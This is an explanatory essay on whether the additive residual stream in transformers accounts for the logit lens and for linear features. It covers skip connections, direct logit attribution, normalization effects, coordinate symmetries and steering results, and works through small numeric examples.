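# Residual stream additivity as an explanation of the logit lens and of linear features

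## The residual stream and the claim built on it

In a transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models, the residual stream is a vector (a list of numbers) to which every layer adds its output. Researchers often use this addition to explain two findings about a model's internal states. The first, called the logit lens, is that the matrix that turns the last internal state into a prediction often gives sensible words when applied to a state from the middle of the network. The second is that concepts such as the sentiment of a film review or the gender of a noun correspond to directions in the space of internal states, called linear features. The usual explanation for both is that the layers share a workspace because they all add to the same vector. But the addition might explain only one of these findings, so the two need separate treatment.

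### Vectors, layers and the output matrix

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. For each token position, the network holds a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers called activations, and each layer computes a new version of this vector. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, $d$ is 1,600.

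One can picture such a vector as an arrow in a space with $d$ axes. A direction is where an arrow points, whatever its length. The dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so the vector (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0) give 3. If the dot product is zero, the two are at right angles and the vector does not extend along that direction at all. A matrix is a stack of such lists, and multiplying a vector by a matrix computes the vector's dot product with each list. This operation is linear, which means that the result for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their separate results.

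Transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. ReLU, a common choice of function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A normalization step rescales the input to each layer to a standard size before the layer processes it.

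After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). Each row's dot product with the normalized vector is that token's score, or logit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### The skip connection

Write $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ for everything the layer computes, normalization included. In a plain network the layer's output replaces its input:

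$$x_{l+1} = F_l(x_l)$$

A skip connection, or residual connection, carries the input around the layer and adds it back unchanged:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Transformers have one around every attention layer and one around every MLP layer, so a full block takes two additions:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

Here the normalization acts only on the copy of the running vector that goes into the layer, and leaves the running vector itself unchanged. If a model normalized after the addition instead, every layer would rescale the sum of everything before it. *StructLens* (2026) ties the term "residual stream" to the first design, called pre-layer-norm, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) restricts its equations to that design.

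Skip connections come from image recognition, where they were used to make deep networks trainable. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a deeper plain network did worse than a shallower one even on its training images. In principle the deeper network should do at least as well, since one could copy the shallow network into it and have the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution or anything as good. A skip connection makes it easy to pass the input through, because the layer only has to output zero. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% but lowered the error of the residual network, or ResNet, from 27.88% to 25.03%. The skip connections added no parameters.

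The same researchers then argued that the path around the layers should carry no operation except addition. The first ResNets applied ReLU after each addition, so their running vector was not a plain sum. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved the function inside the branch, which gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l)$$

In a plain network, which has no skip connections, the final vector is $x_0$ multiplied by a long series of matrices (ignoring the nonlinear functions). "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" also reports tests of altered skip connections in a 110-layer network for small images. Halving both the skip signal and the layer's output raised the error from 6.61% to 12.35%. Replacing the plain copy on the skip path with a learned linear map raised it to 12.22%, even though that map could have learned to copy its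 input. The paper therefore attributes the higher error to difficulty in training rather than to a limit on what the altered networks could represent.

Researchers have since offered several explanations for why skip connections help. The ones listed in *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) are that layers can easily leave their input almost unchanged, that the training signal travels along short paths, and that deep residual networks resemble differential equations solved in small steps. None of these is about what a vector in the middle of the network means.

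### From training aid to shared channel

That question came in with interpretability research, the attempt to work out what trained networks compute. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out to reverse engineer very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they recast the running sum as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by the layer's input matrices, and writes to it by multiplying the layer's result by an output matrix and adding the product. (With the attention weights held fixed, everything between an attention layer's read and its write is linear too.)

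On this account, any two layers are directly linked, however many others lie between them. If an early layer writes through the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads through $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ describes how much of the early layer's output the later layer reads. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Normalization makes this description slightly inexact. Most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices, but the model also divides each vector by a measure of its spread, which changes with the input.

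A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons (the numbers between an MLP layer's two matrices) and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) do this. They had reason to expect it because so many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to write to. Layers can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces, that is, separate sets of directions.

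The individual entries of the vector have no special role in this scheme, because rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Any meaning a direction has must therefore come from the matrices that write and read along it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, still describes the residual stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". *How to track your tangent space* (2026) defines it more cautiously as a sequence of vector spaces, one per layer, each with $d$ dimensions. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, but the first suggests that a direction at layer 5 still means the same thing at layer 20, while the second leaves that open.

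### The claim in four premises

The link between addition and readable middle layers is older than the channel picture. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and asked why it should work. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 does but rotate the vector at every layer, and applying the output matrix to its middle layers would then give nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Skip connections make it easy to leave a vector unchanged, which "tends to keep things in the same basis", and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones.

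Later versions are often blunter. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 blog post, goes straight from layers that add without replacing to an early vector that sits in the same space as the final one, and from there to the logit lens, before calling the lens's assumption faulty. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a critical note, reports a common argument that the stream's linearity validates both the logit lens and steering vectors, which are directions that a researcher adds to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Spelled out, the claim has four premises:

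1. Every layer adds its output to one vector.
2. So all layers share coordinates: a given direction means the same thing at every layer.
3. So the output matrix can read the middle layers.
4. So the network stores concepts as directions.

Premise 1 is about architecture, and anyone can check it in the model's code. An operation on the running vector other than addition, such as the ReLU in the first ResNets, would count against it.

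Premise 2 requires layers to represent a concept along the same direction, not only in vectors of the same dimension. Suppose $d$ is 2, a middle layer marks plural nouns by adding (1, 0), and the last layers mark them by adding (0, 1). Both additions go into the same vector, but "plural" has two directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes this possibility, in which each layer stores a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation and only the last layers have to match $W_U$. Researchers can test for this by training a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, at one layer and trying it at another. If a concept is easy to read at both layers but needs a different direction at each, that counts against premise 2.

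Premise 3 could fail even if the layers shared coordinates perfectly. It also requires the middle layers to write along directions that the rows of $W_U$ pick up, and Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding matrix mostly uses a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A model whose directions keep their meaning from layer to layer while the logit lens still returns nonsense would be evidence against this premise.

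Testing premise 4 requires a definition of "linear feature". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, so each concept has to be tested separately. Here a concept counts as a linear feature if a linear map can read it from the model's activations and adding its direction to them changes it. If a model demonstrably uses a concept that fails either test, that would be evidence against premise 4 for that concept.

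However, a failed linear probe is, on its own, weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a feature linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose pieces they were rather than by their color.

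The "so" before premise 4 marks the weakest step in the argument, because people who argue for linear features often don't mention addition. *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, the blog post that reported the Othello result, argues that networks are mostly matrix multiplications, so the next layer can easily extract features stored as directions. This argument concerns how layers read features, and on its face it also applies to plain networks. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* starts from the stream as a bottleneck that intermediate results must pass through, but adds the linear representation hypothesis as a separate assumption to conclude that those results are directions. *DL models are secretly linear* (2023) counts the success of the logit lens as evidence for linear representations, which conflates the two questions. It then lists six possible reasons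 for linearity, and the skip connection is not among them.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that addition is the source of these properties can mean three things of very different strength. ResNets show the difference in a simpler setting. He and colleagues found that plain and residual networks were about equally accurate at 18 layers. At 34 layers the residual network was better by 3.5 percentage points, but the plain one still learned to classify images. So the skip connection helped accuracy at that depth but wasn't necessary for it. The table applies the same distinction to the two properties.

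| Addition is… | Meaning | Evidence against, for the logit lens | Evidence against, for linear features |
|---|---|---|---|
| necessary | Without skip connections the property does not appear | A network without skip connections whose middle layers the output matrix can read | A network without skip connections that has linear features |
| sufficient | With skip connections the property always appears | A transformer with skip connections whose middle layers give nonsense | A transformer with skip connections that uses concepts but does not store them along directions |
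| helpful | Skip connections make the property stronger or more common | Equally good networks with and without them that are equally readable | Equally good networks with and without them whose features are equally linear |

A single model can be a counterexample to the claim that additivity is sufficient for the logit lens to work, or to the claim that it is necessary. For example, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, both transformers with skip connections. This result counts against sufficiency but doesn't bear on whether additivity is necessary or helpful.

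More careful writers tend to have the helpful reading in mind. That is the sense of "tends to" in *interpreting GPT*. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* denies that the architecture guarantees anything useful, but even it says that skip connections very likely make additive solutions easier to learn. This reading is also the hardest to test. Deep networks tend to train worse without skip connections, so a plain network with unreadable middle layers may simply be badly trained. A fair comparison has to match the two networks on performance and train the plain one from the start, because cutting the skip connections out of a finished model shows only what that model had come to depend on.

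## What adding layer outputs guarantees

Because every layer adds its output to one vector, each logit of a transformer is an exact sum with one term per layer. This follows from premise 1 alone and holds for any weights, trained or random. The guarantee is limited, though, because each layer's output depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

### One term per layer

Take a single token position. Let $c_0$ be the embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for the input token, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that the attention and MLP layers write at that position. The final vector is

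$$x_L = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n$$

The final normalization comes next. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square $s(x)$, which is the square root of the average squared entry, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. One can fold those constants into the unembedding matrix. If $u_t$ is the resulting row for token $t$, then

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{u_t \cdot x_L}{s(x_L)} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \frac{u_t \cdot c_j}{s(x_L)}$$

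The second step uses only the linearity of the dot product. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average entry and adds a learned vector at the end. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the subtraction is a fixed linear map, and the learned vector just adds a term that is the same for every input.

Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. It works because every term has the same denominator, $s(x_L)$, computed once from the complete final vector. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) states that the final normalization is linear if the scale is treated as fixed at its value in the actual run.

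*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the method to study why a model sometimes outputs a word that the prompt forbids. On prompts the paper classes as high-pressure, the MLP at layer 27 added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit when the model output the word and 9.7 when it did not. Attention at the same layer lowered the logit by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Most of the difference at that layer therefore came from the MLP.

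Each term in the sum can itself be made up of larger terms that partly cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) describes a prompt on which the last layer contributed only 0.7 to the margin between candidate words. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but other features, such as those for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of that.

The terms add up to a token's logit, but *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that they do not add up to its probability, because softmax is nonlinear. With two candidate tokens, adding 2 to one token's logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 98% to only 99.7%.

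### A network with two layers

A network with two dimensions and no normalization can show what the sum does not determine. The model reads token A's logit from coordinate 1 and token B's from coordinate 2. The embedding is (1, 0), and layer 1 writes (0, 2). Layer 2 subtracts 1 from the second coordinate of its input, applies ReLU, and writes (1, −1) times the result. Its input is (1, 2), so it writes (1, −1).

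| | Vector | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 writes | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Reading after layer 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 writes | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Final reading | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Each final logit is exactly the sum of its contributions, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for A and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for B. But after layer 1, B's logit is 2 and A's is only 1, so additivity does not guarantee that an intermediate reading predicts the final one.

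If we add (0, 1), which points at token B, to the embedding and hold layer 1's write fixed, layer 2 receives (1, 3) and writes (2, −2). The final vector changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1). It would have been (2, 2) if layer 2's write had stayed the same. The added vector is still in the sum, but it also changes layer 2's write by (1, −1), which cancels it on coordinate 2 and adds 1 to coordinate 1, so the addition raises only token A.

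The change in the final vector is not even proportional to the vector added. Adding (0, 1) changes the final vector by (1, 0), so if the effect were proportional, adding (0, −2) would change it by (−2, 0). Instead, the change is (−1, −1), because layer 2's input falls below the threshold and the layer writes nothing.

Direct logit attribution can also misrepresent a layer's total effect on the prediction. Layer 1's terms are 0 for A and 2 for B. But without layer 1's write, layer 2 would receive (1, 0) and write nothing, leaving a final vector of (1, 0). Layer 1 therefore raises both tokens' logits by 1, and its effect on A comes entirely through layer 2.

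If the layers were linear, one could trace such indirect effects exactly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, write out this case. Suppose layer 1 multiplies its input by a matrix $A_1$ and layer 2 by $A_2$, with no final normalization. For an input $x_0$, the logits are

$$W_U(I + A_2)(I + A_1)x_0 = W_U x_0 + W_U A_1 x_0 + W_U A_2 x_0 + W_U A_2 A_1 x_0$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Each term is a path from input to output that passes through some of the layers and skips the others. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ paths, or 4,096 for 12 layers.

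Nonlinear layers break this split, because a layer's output for a sum of two vectors is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. In the changed example, layer 2 would write nothing if given only the embedding (1, 1), and (1, −1) if given only layer 1's output, but it writes (2, −2) when given their sum. Chen and colleagues prove that an exact split still exists if ReLU is the only nonlinearity, but its weights have to change with the input. In general, their method leaves a remainder.

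### What normalization does to the sum

The final normalization causes a separate problem. Taking a layer's write out of the final vector also changes $s(x_L)$, which rescales every other term.

Suppose the example ended with RMSNorm. The final vector (2, 1) has a root mean square of 1.58, so the logits become 1.26 for A and 0.63 for B. The embedding's terms are 0.63 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting the embedding from the final vector, with both layers' writes unchanged, leaves (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1, so both logits are 1. A's logit falls by 0.26 rather than 0.63, and B's rises by 0.37 even though the embedding had no term in it.

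To see how much this matters in a real model, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They defined the direct effect of a write $c$ as

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_L) - W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_L - c)$$

For the correct next token, the two measures differed by 49% of the average size of the direct effect. The researchers then fine-tuned the model while replacing each normalization's changing scale with a fixed number. In the resulting model the difference was zero.

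Without the nonlinear part of normalization, GPT-2's loss on held-out web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned with normalization in place. So GPT-2 performs almost as well without this nonlinearity, which was the only thing that kept direct logit attribution from matching the direct effect.

Removing normalization did not make the network as a whole behave linearly. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate how a change in the middle of the network affects the output. It was no more accurate without normalization, and they suspect the network's other nonlinearities are the reason.

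Normalization inside the network has a similar effect on the paths between layers. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a variable reweighting of every path that goes through a given normalization step, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers.

### Hewitt's argument

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects to this description in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A function is linear with respect to particular inputs, so he asks which inputs the description refers to.

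The residual stream is linear in the outputs of the layers, since a late vector is their sum, each with a weight of one. However, later outputs depend on earlier ones, so we can't predict from the sum alone what happens when one of them changes. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$. If the stream were linear in a useful sense, a later vector would change by $v$, or at least by some simple function of $v$. Hewitt argues that neither is true, because every layer after $q$ now has a different input and produces a different output. The change is not a simple function of $v$ mainly because the MLPs and the normalization are nonlinear. Attention complicates it further by bringing in information from other token positions.

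Hewitt then points out that a plain network's current vector is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the most recent layer and zero on all earlier layers. If that were enough to make a network linear, every network would be linear.

The linearity may lie in how each layer reads and writes, which is closer to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, but reading linearly does not restrict what a layer computes afterwards. An MLP starts with a linear step and can still approximate complicated functions. A layer does ignore any direction its input matrix does not pick up, but Hewitt notes that this rules nothing out if the matrix picks up all $d$ dimensions.

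Hewitt argues that normalization prevents what an MLP writes to the stream from having the form one would expect, a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. In the formula in the note, the MLP normalizes its result before adding it to the stream, so doubling every neuron's activation would not double what it adds.

This last step depends on where the model normalizes. In the pre-layer-norm design, nothing rescales a layer's output, so the output is exactly linear in the neurons' activations, and each neuron has its own term in the direct logit attribution. The output is still not linear in the stream. With RMSNorm, for example, doubling a layer's input leaves its output unchanged. For most of the transformers discussed here, then, Hewitt is wrong about how neurons write to the stream but right that a layer's output is not a linear function of its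 input.

Hewitt concludes that the architecture gives no reason in advance to trust the logit lens or steering vectors. Whether they work is an empirical question, so researchers should judge each method by its results.

### The path that plain networks lack

In both plain networks and transformers, the final vector can be written as a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, but the weights differ. In a plain network, every layer before the last has a weight of zero, so direct logit attribution would credit the whole logit to the last layer. In a transformer, every layer has a weight of one, so its output is added to the final vector unchanged.

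The difference shows up in the derivative, which describes how a small change in a middle vector affects the final one. He and colleagues derived it for residual networks as part of their explanation of why skip connections help training:

$$\frac{\partial x_L}{\partial x_l} = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1} F_i(x_i)$$

The $I$ is the direct path. In a plain network, the derivative is a product of one matrix per layer, so a change reaches the output only by passing through every later layer, and it is lost if any of them is insensitive to it.

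The weight of exactly one also matters. If each skip connection multiplied its input by 0.5, an early vector would halve in size at every step. In the 110-layer network that He and colleagues tested, which has 54 skip connections, the direct path would carry less than a quadrillionth of the first vector.

But a direct path does not guarantee that an added vector has the effect its direction suggests. In the two-layer example, the derivative of the final vector with respect to layer 2's input is

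$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\0 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The direct path is there, but layer 2's contribution cancels it for token B.

For very large additions there is a guarantee. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, consider adding $\alpha v$ to the stream at layer $\ell$, at every token position, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They write the resulting logits as

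$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(x_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

Here $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of the later layers' outputs. Because each layer normalizes its input, $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded as $\alpha$ grows. The direct path therefore eventually dominates, and the logits approach $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$.

This result does not apply to the two-layer example because layer 2 reads the stream without normalizing it. If layer 2 applied RMSNorm to its input, the normalized second coordinate could not exceed 1.41, so the layer could add at most (0.41, −0.41) to the stream. A large enough addition to coordinate 2 would then favour B. Normalization therefore stops the layers from cancelling very large additions, even though it also makes them less linear.

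This guarantee has little practical use, because in the limit of large additions the prediction no longer depends on the prompt. Steering in practice uses smaller additions, whose effects depend on how the later layers respond.

### How added vectors travel in trained models

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured that response. They trained vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning when added to the stream at one layer, then recorded how much each later layer's vector changed. If an added vector passed through the later layers unchanged, the change would be the same for every token, and its cosine similarity with the average change would be 1. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the similarity was at least 0.8 one layer later. It then fell gradually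 but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again in later layers. The later layers clearly altered the effect without making it unpredictable.

The same researchers tested how much of the benefit came through the direct path. When they added the vector trained for the next-to-last layer after the last layer instead, where no layer could process it, the model's accuracy fell. When they added it between the last layer's attention and its MLP, the model kept more than half of the gain. The vector thus worked partly through the direct path and partly through the MLP.

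Small changes to the stream vector can have little effect on later layers. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the vector at the next-to-last layer moved. In six models, it moved little until the angle of rotation passed a threshold. The thresholds for rotating towards mixtures of two directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, also departed from the ellipse that a linear response would produce.

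*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which the output barely changes within a region of the stream and then changes abruptly at its boundary. Models with random weights did not have these regions. They appeared during training, and their boundaries sharpened as training continued. The skip connections are the same before and after training, so the effect of an added vector must depend heavily on what the layers have learned.

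The gap between direct and total effects also matters when researchers look for the parts of a model that do a given job. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads by how strongly their output at the relevant place in a long prompt points towards the answer token. The paper compares these scores with a causal test that copies a head's output from a run that contains the relevant passage into a run that does not. Both methods found most of their top heads in the later layers, but their top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

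The overlap may be low partly because some heads write vectors that favour the answer only after a later MLP has processed them, which the direct score cannot detect. The causal test can also understate a head's importance, because other heads can make up for the one it changes. The low overlap shows that a large direct term is different from a large causal effect, but direct scores are still useful, since removing the heads they ranked highest sharply reduced retrieval.

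Hewitt accepts that additive methods often work to some extent, perhaps because skip connections make additive solutions easier to learn. This is compatible with the reply from the direct path. Addition could therefore help explain the logit lens and linear features through its effect on training, even though the algebra guarantees neither.

### What premise 1 gives by itself

The logit lens at a middle layer gives the model's final top token exactly when adding the later layers' terms leaves the same token on top. This is because the final logits are the logit lens reading at that layer plus the later layers' terms, apart from the scale of the normalization. With RMSNorm, that scale doesn't affect which token comes first.

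Whether this condition holds depends on the size and direction of the later layers' writes, and premise 1 limits neither. A layer can even replace its input $x$ with an unrelated vector $g(x)$ by writing $g(x) - x$. Linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary, although Hewitt writes that the lens would need a linear relation between the middle layers and the last. A linear later layer could ruin the reading by swapping two coordinates, while a very nonlinear one would leave it intact if it wrote only small vectors.

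Premise 1 guarantees even less about linear features, because the sum is exact whatever the layers write. A layer could arrange the days of the week in a circle, or mark plural nouns along a different direction in every sentence, and each logit would still split into one term per layer. But if a layer writes a concept along a fixed direction, the skip connections carry that vector to every later layer. Without skip connections, each layer in between would have to learn to pass it on.

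## Whether skip connections give all layers the same coordinates

Premise 2 requires that a direction mean the same thing at two different layers, which an exact sum of layer outputs cannot establish. A better test is how much one can change a network's internal vectors without changing what the network computes. In a network without skip connections, one can change the coordinates at each layer separately, so a middle layer's coordinates need not match those of the output matrix, whereas with skip connections the coordinates of all layers have to change together.

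### One change of coordinates for every layer

Take a plain transformer without normalization. Let $x$ be the vector passed between two layers, and let $Q$ be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, undoes it. Multiply the earlier layer's output matrix by $Q$, so that the layer produces $Qx$ instead of $x$, and multiply the next layer's input matrices by $Q^{-1}$. The next layer then computes

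$$(W_{in}Q^{-1})(Qx) = W_{in}x$$

which is what it computed before, so the network gives the same predictions for every input. But the logit lens at this point now gives $W_U Qx$ instead of $W_U x$. Each gap between layers can have its own $Q$.

With skip connections this no longer works. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, write out what happens when one applies $Q$ to the output of an MLP layer with its skip connection:

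$$Q\big(x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)\big) = Qx + (QW_{out})\,\sigma\big((W_{in}Q^{-1})\,Qx\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the layer's nonlinear function. The matrices inside the layer can absorb $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$, but the skip path has no matrix and copies its input unchanged. So if $Q$ is applied to the vector after the layer, it must also be applied to the vector before it. The same holds for attention. Every layer must therefore use the same $Q$, as must the embedding and unembedding matrices.

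Mijoski and Karbevski study which functions a network can compute rather than the logit lens, but their result implies that the change of coordinates leaves the lens's reading unchanged. The unembedding matrix becomes $W_UQ^{-1}$ and a middle layer's vector $x$ becomes $Qx$, so the reading is still $W_UQ^{-1}Qx = W_Ux$.

For example, let $W_U$ be the identity matrix, so that token A's logit is the first coordinate and token B's the second. Let the middle vector be (2, 1), and let $Q$ swap the two coordinates.

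| | Middle vector | Output matrix | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (2, 1) | identity | 2 | 1 |
| Plain network, swapped at this layer only | (1, 2) | identity | 1 | 2 |
| Network with skip connections, swapped throughout | (1, 2) | swap | 2 | 1 |

The two versions of the plain network make identical predictions, but the lens gives a higher score to A in one and to B in the other. A suitable $Q$ could turn (2, 1) into any other nonzero vector. A plain network's performance therefore doesn't constrain the result of applying the output matrix to its middle layers. Training might still happen to produce coordinates that suit the output matrix, so this doesn't prove that plain networks have unreadable middle layers.

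Removing some of the skip connections is enough to let layers use different coordinates. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *$W_K, W_V$ is Probably All You Need*, consider transformers without normalization that have skip connections around attention but not around the MLPs. Each block can then receive its input in one set of coordinates and produce its output in another. They choose the coordinates so that one of the three input matrices in every attention layer becomes the identity and can be dropped. With all skip connections in place, they can do this reliably for only one layer, unless the layers share their weights.

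Layers share coordinates only if the skip connections also copy the vector unchanged. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), a method for compressing language models, inserts orthogonal matrices into the skip connections to convert the vector from one layer's coordinates to the next's. The model's output stays the same, but its layers no longer share coordinates.

### What normalization and ReLU leave free

Normalization allows fewer changes of coordinates, because a $Q$ that stretched some directions more than others would change the scale by which RMSNorm divides. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space, are still allowed because they leave all lengths unchanged.

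*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that any orthogonal matrix $Q$ can be applied to a transformer with RMSNorm without changing its output. The residual connections require the same $Q$ everywhere, from the embedding to the output matrix. The paper uses this result to compress models, because after a suitable rotation some coordinates matter so little that they can be deleted.

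LayerNorm is more restrictive because it also subtracts the average entry. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction and the learned constants into the neighbouring weights, which gives an equivalent model with RMSNorm.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, give a shorter list of allowed changes for standard transformers. It contains only changes inside attention heads and reorderings of the heads, so the stream can't be rotated. According to Mijoski and Karbevski, the proof relies on the identity being the only $Q$ compatible with LayerNorm when its learned constants are typical. The two results seem to differ because Ashkboos and colleagues move those constants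 first.

None of this shows that skip connections give all layers of a plain transformer the same coordinates. With RMSNorm, each layer can still have its own orthogonal change of coordinates $Q$, including one that swaps two coordinates.

Many plain networks outside language modelling apply ReLU to each layer's output, with no output matrix after it, so a change of coordinates has to pass through ReLU. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, point out that reorderings of a layer's units do pass through, while more general linear maps do not. One can also multiply a unit by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by the same number, since ReLU(3z) is 3 ReLU(z). Each unit therefore keeps its identity, but its place in the list is arbitrary. This is enough to make the reading arbitrary, because the swap in the example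 is a reordering.

Skip connections also tie these reorderings together. To match the units of two separately trained networks, Tatro and colleagues could find the best reordering for each layer by itself when the networks were simple feed-forward ones. For a 32-layer ResNet, they had to find one shared reordering for all the layers that skip connections join within a residual block, while the layers in between kept their own.

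### Moving a concept within fixed coordinates

Skip connections thus make a reading from a middle layer well defined, in that relabelling the network's internals cannot change it, but they don't make it meaningful. In the earlier example of plural nouns, a later MLP can move the concept to its new direction with one neuron. If the neuron reads the first coordinate, applies ReLU, and adds (−1, 1) times the result to the residual stream, it turns (2, 0) into (0, 2). The skip connection still copies the old vector, and all layers still use the same coordinates.

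Premise 2 therefore combines two claims. The first is that it makes sense to compare directions at different layers, and skip connections ensure this. In a transformer with RMSNorm, for example, applying the same orthogonal $Q$ to both a middle vector and the final one leaves the angle between them unchanged. In a plain network, one could rotate either vector separately and get any angle. The second claim is that a concept keeps its direction from layer to layer, which depends on what the layers have learned to write.

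Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, studied what layers do with existing features in a small image classifier. A ResNet's stream consists of channels, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each place in the image. ResNet18 applies ReLU after every addition, so single channels are natural units to study, unlike single coordinates in a transformer.

For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates the channel in the block's input and another that strongly activates what the block adds to it. The mix ratio compares how the channel responds to the two images after the addition:

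$$M = \frac{\text{output's response to the input's preferred image}}{\text{output's response to the block's preferred image}}$$

A high ratio means that the old feature skips past the block, a ratio near 1 means that the block mixes the old and new features, and a low ratio means that the new feature overwrites the old one. Longon found all three. In blocks that reduce the image's resolution, most channels overwrite the old feature, but these blocks are weak evidence about plain skip connections because their skip path contains a learned convolution instead of a copy. The last block has a plain copy, and all of its channels had a ratio below 0.25. The other blocks with plain copies had a wider spread of ratios.

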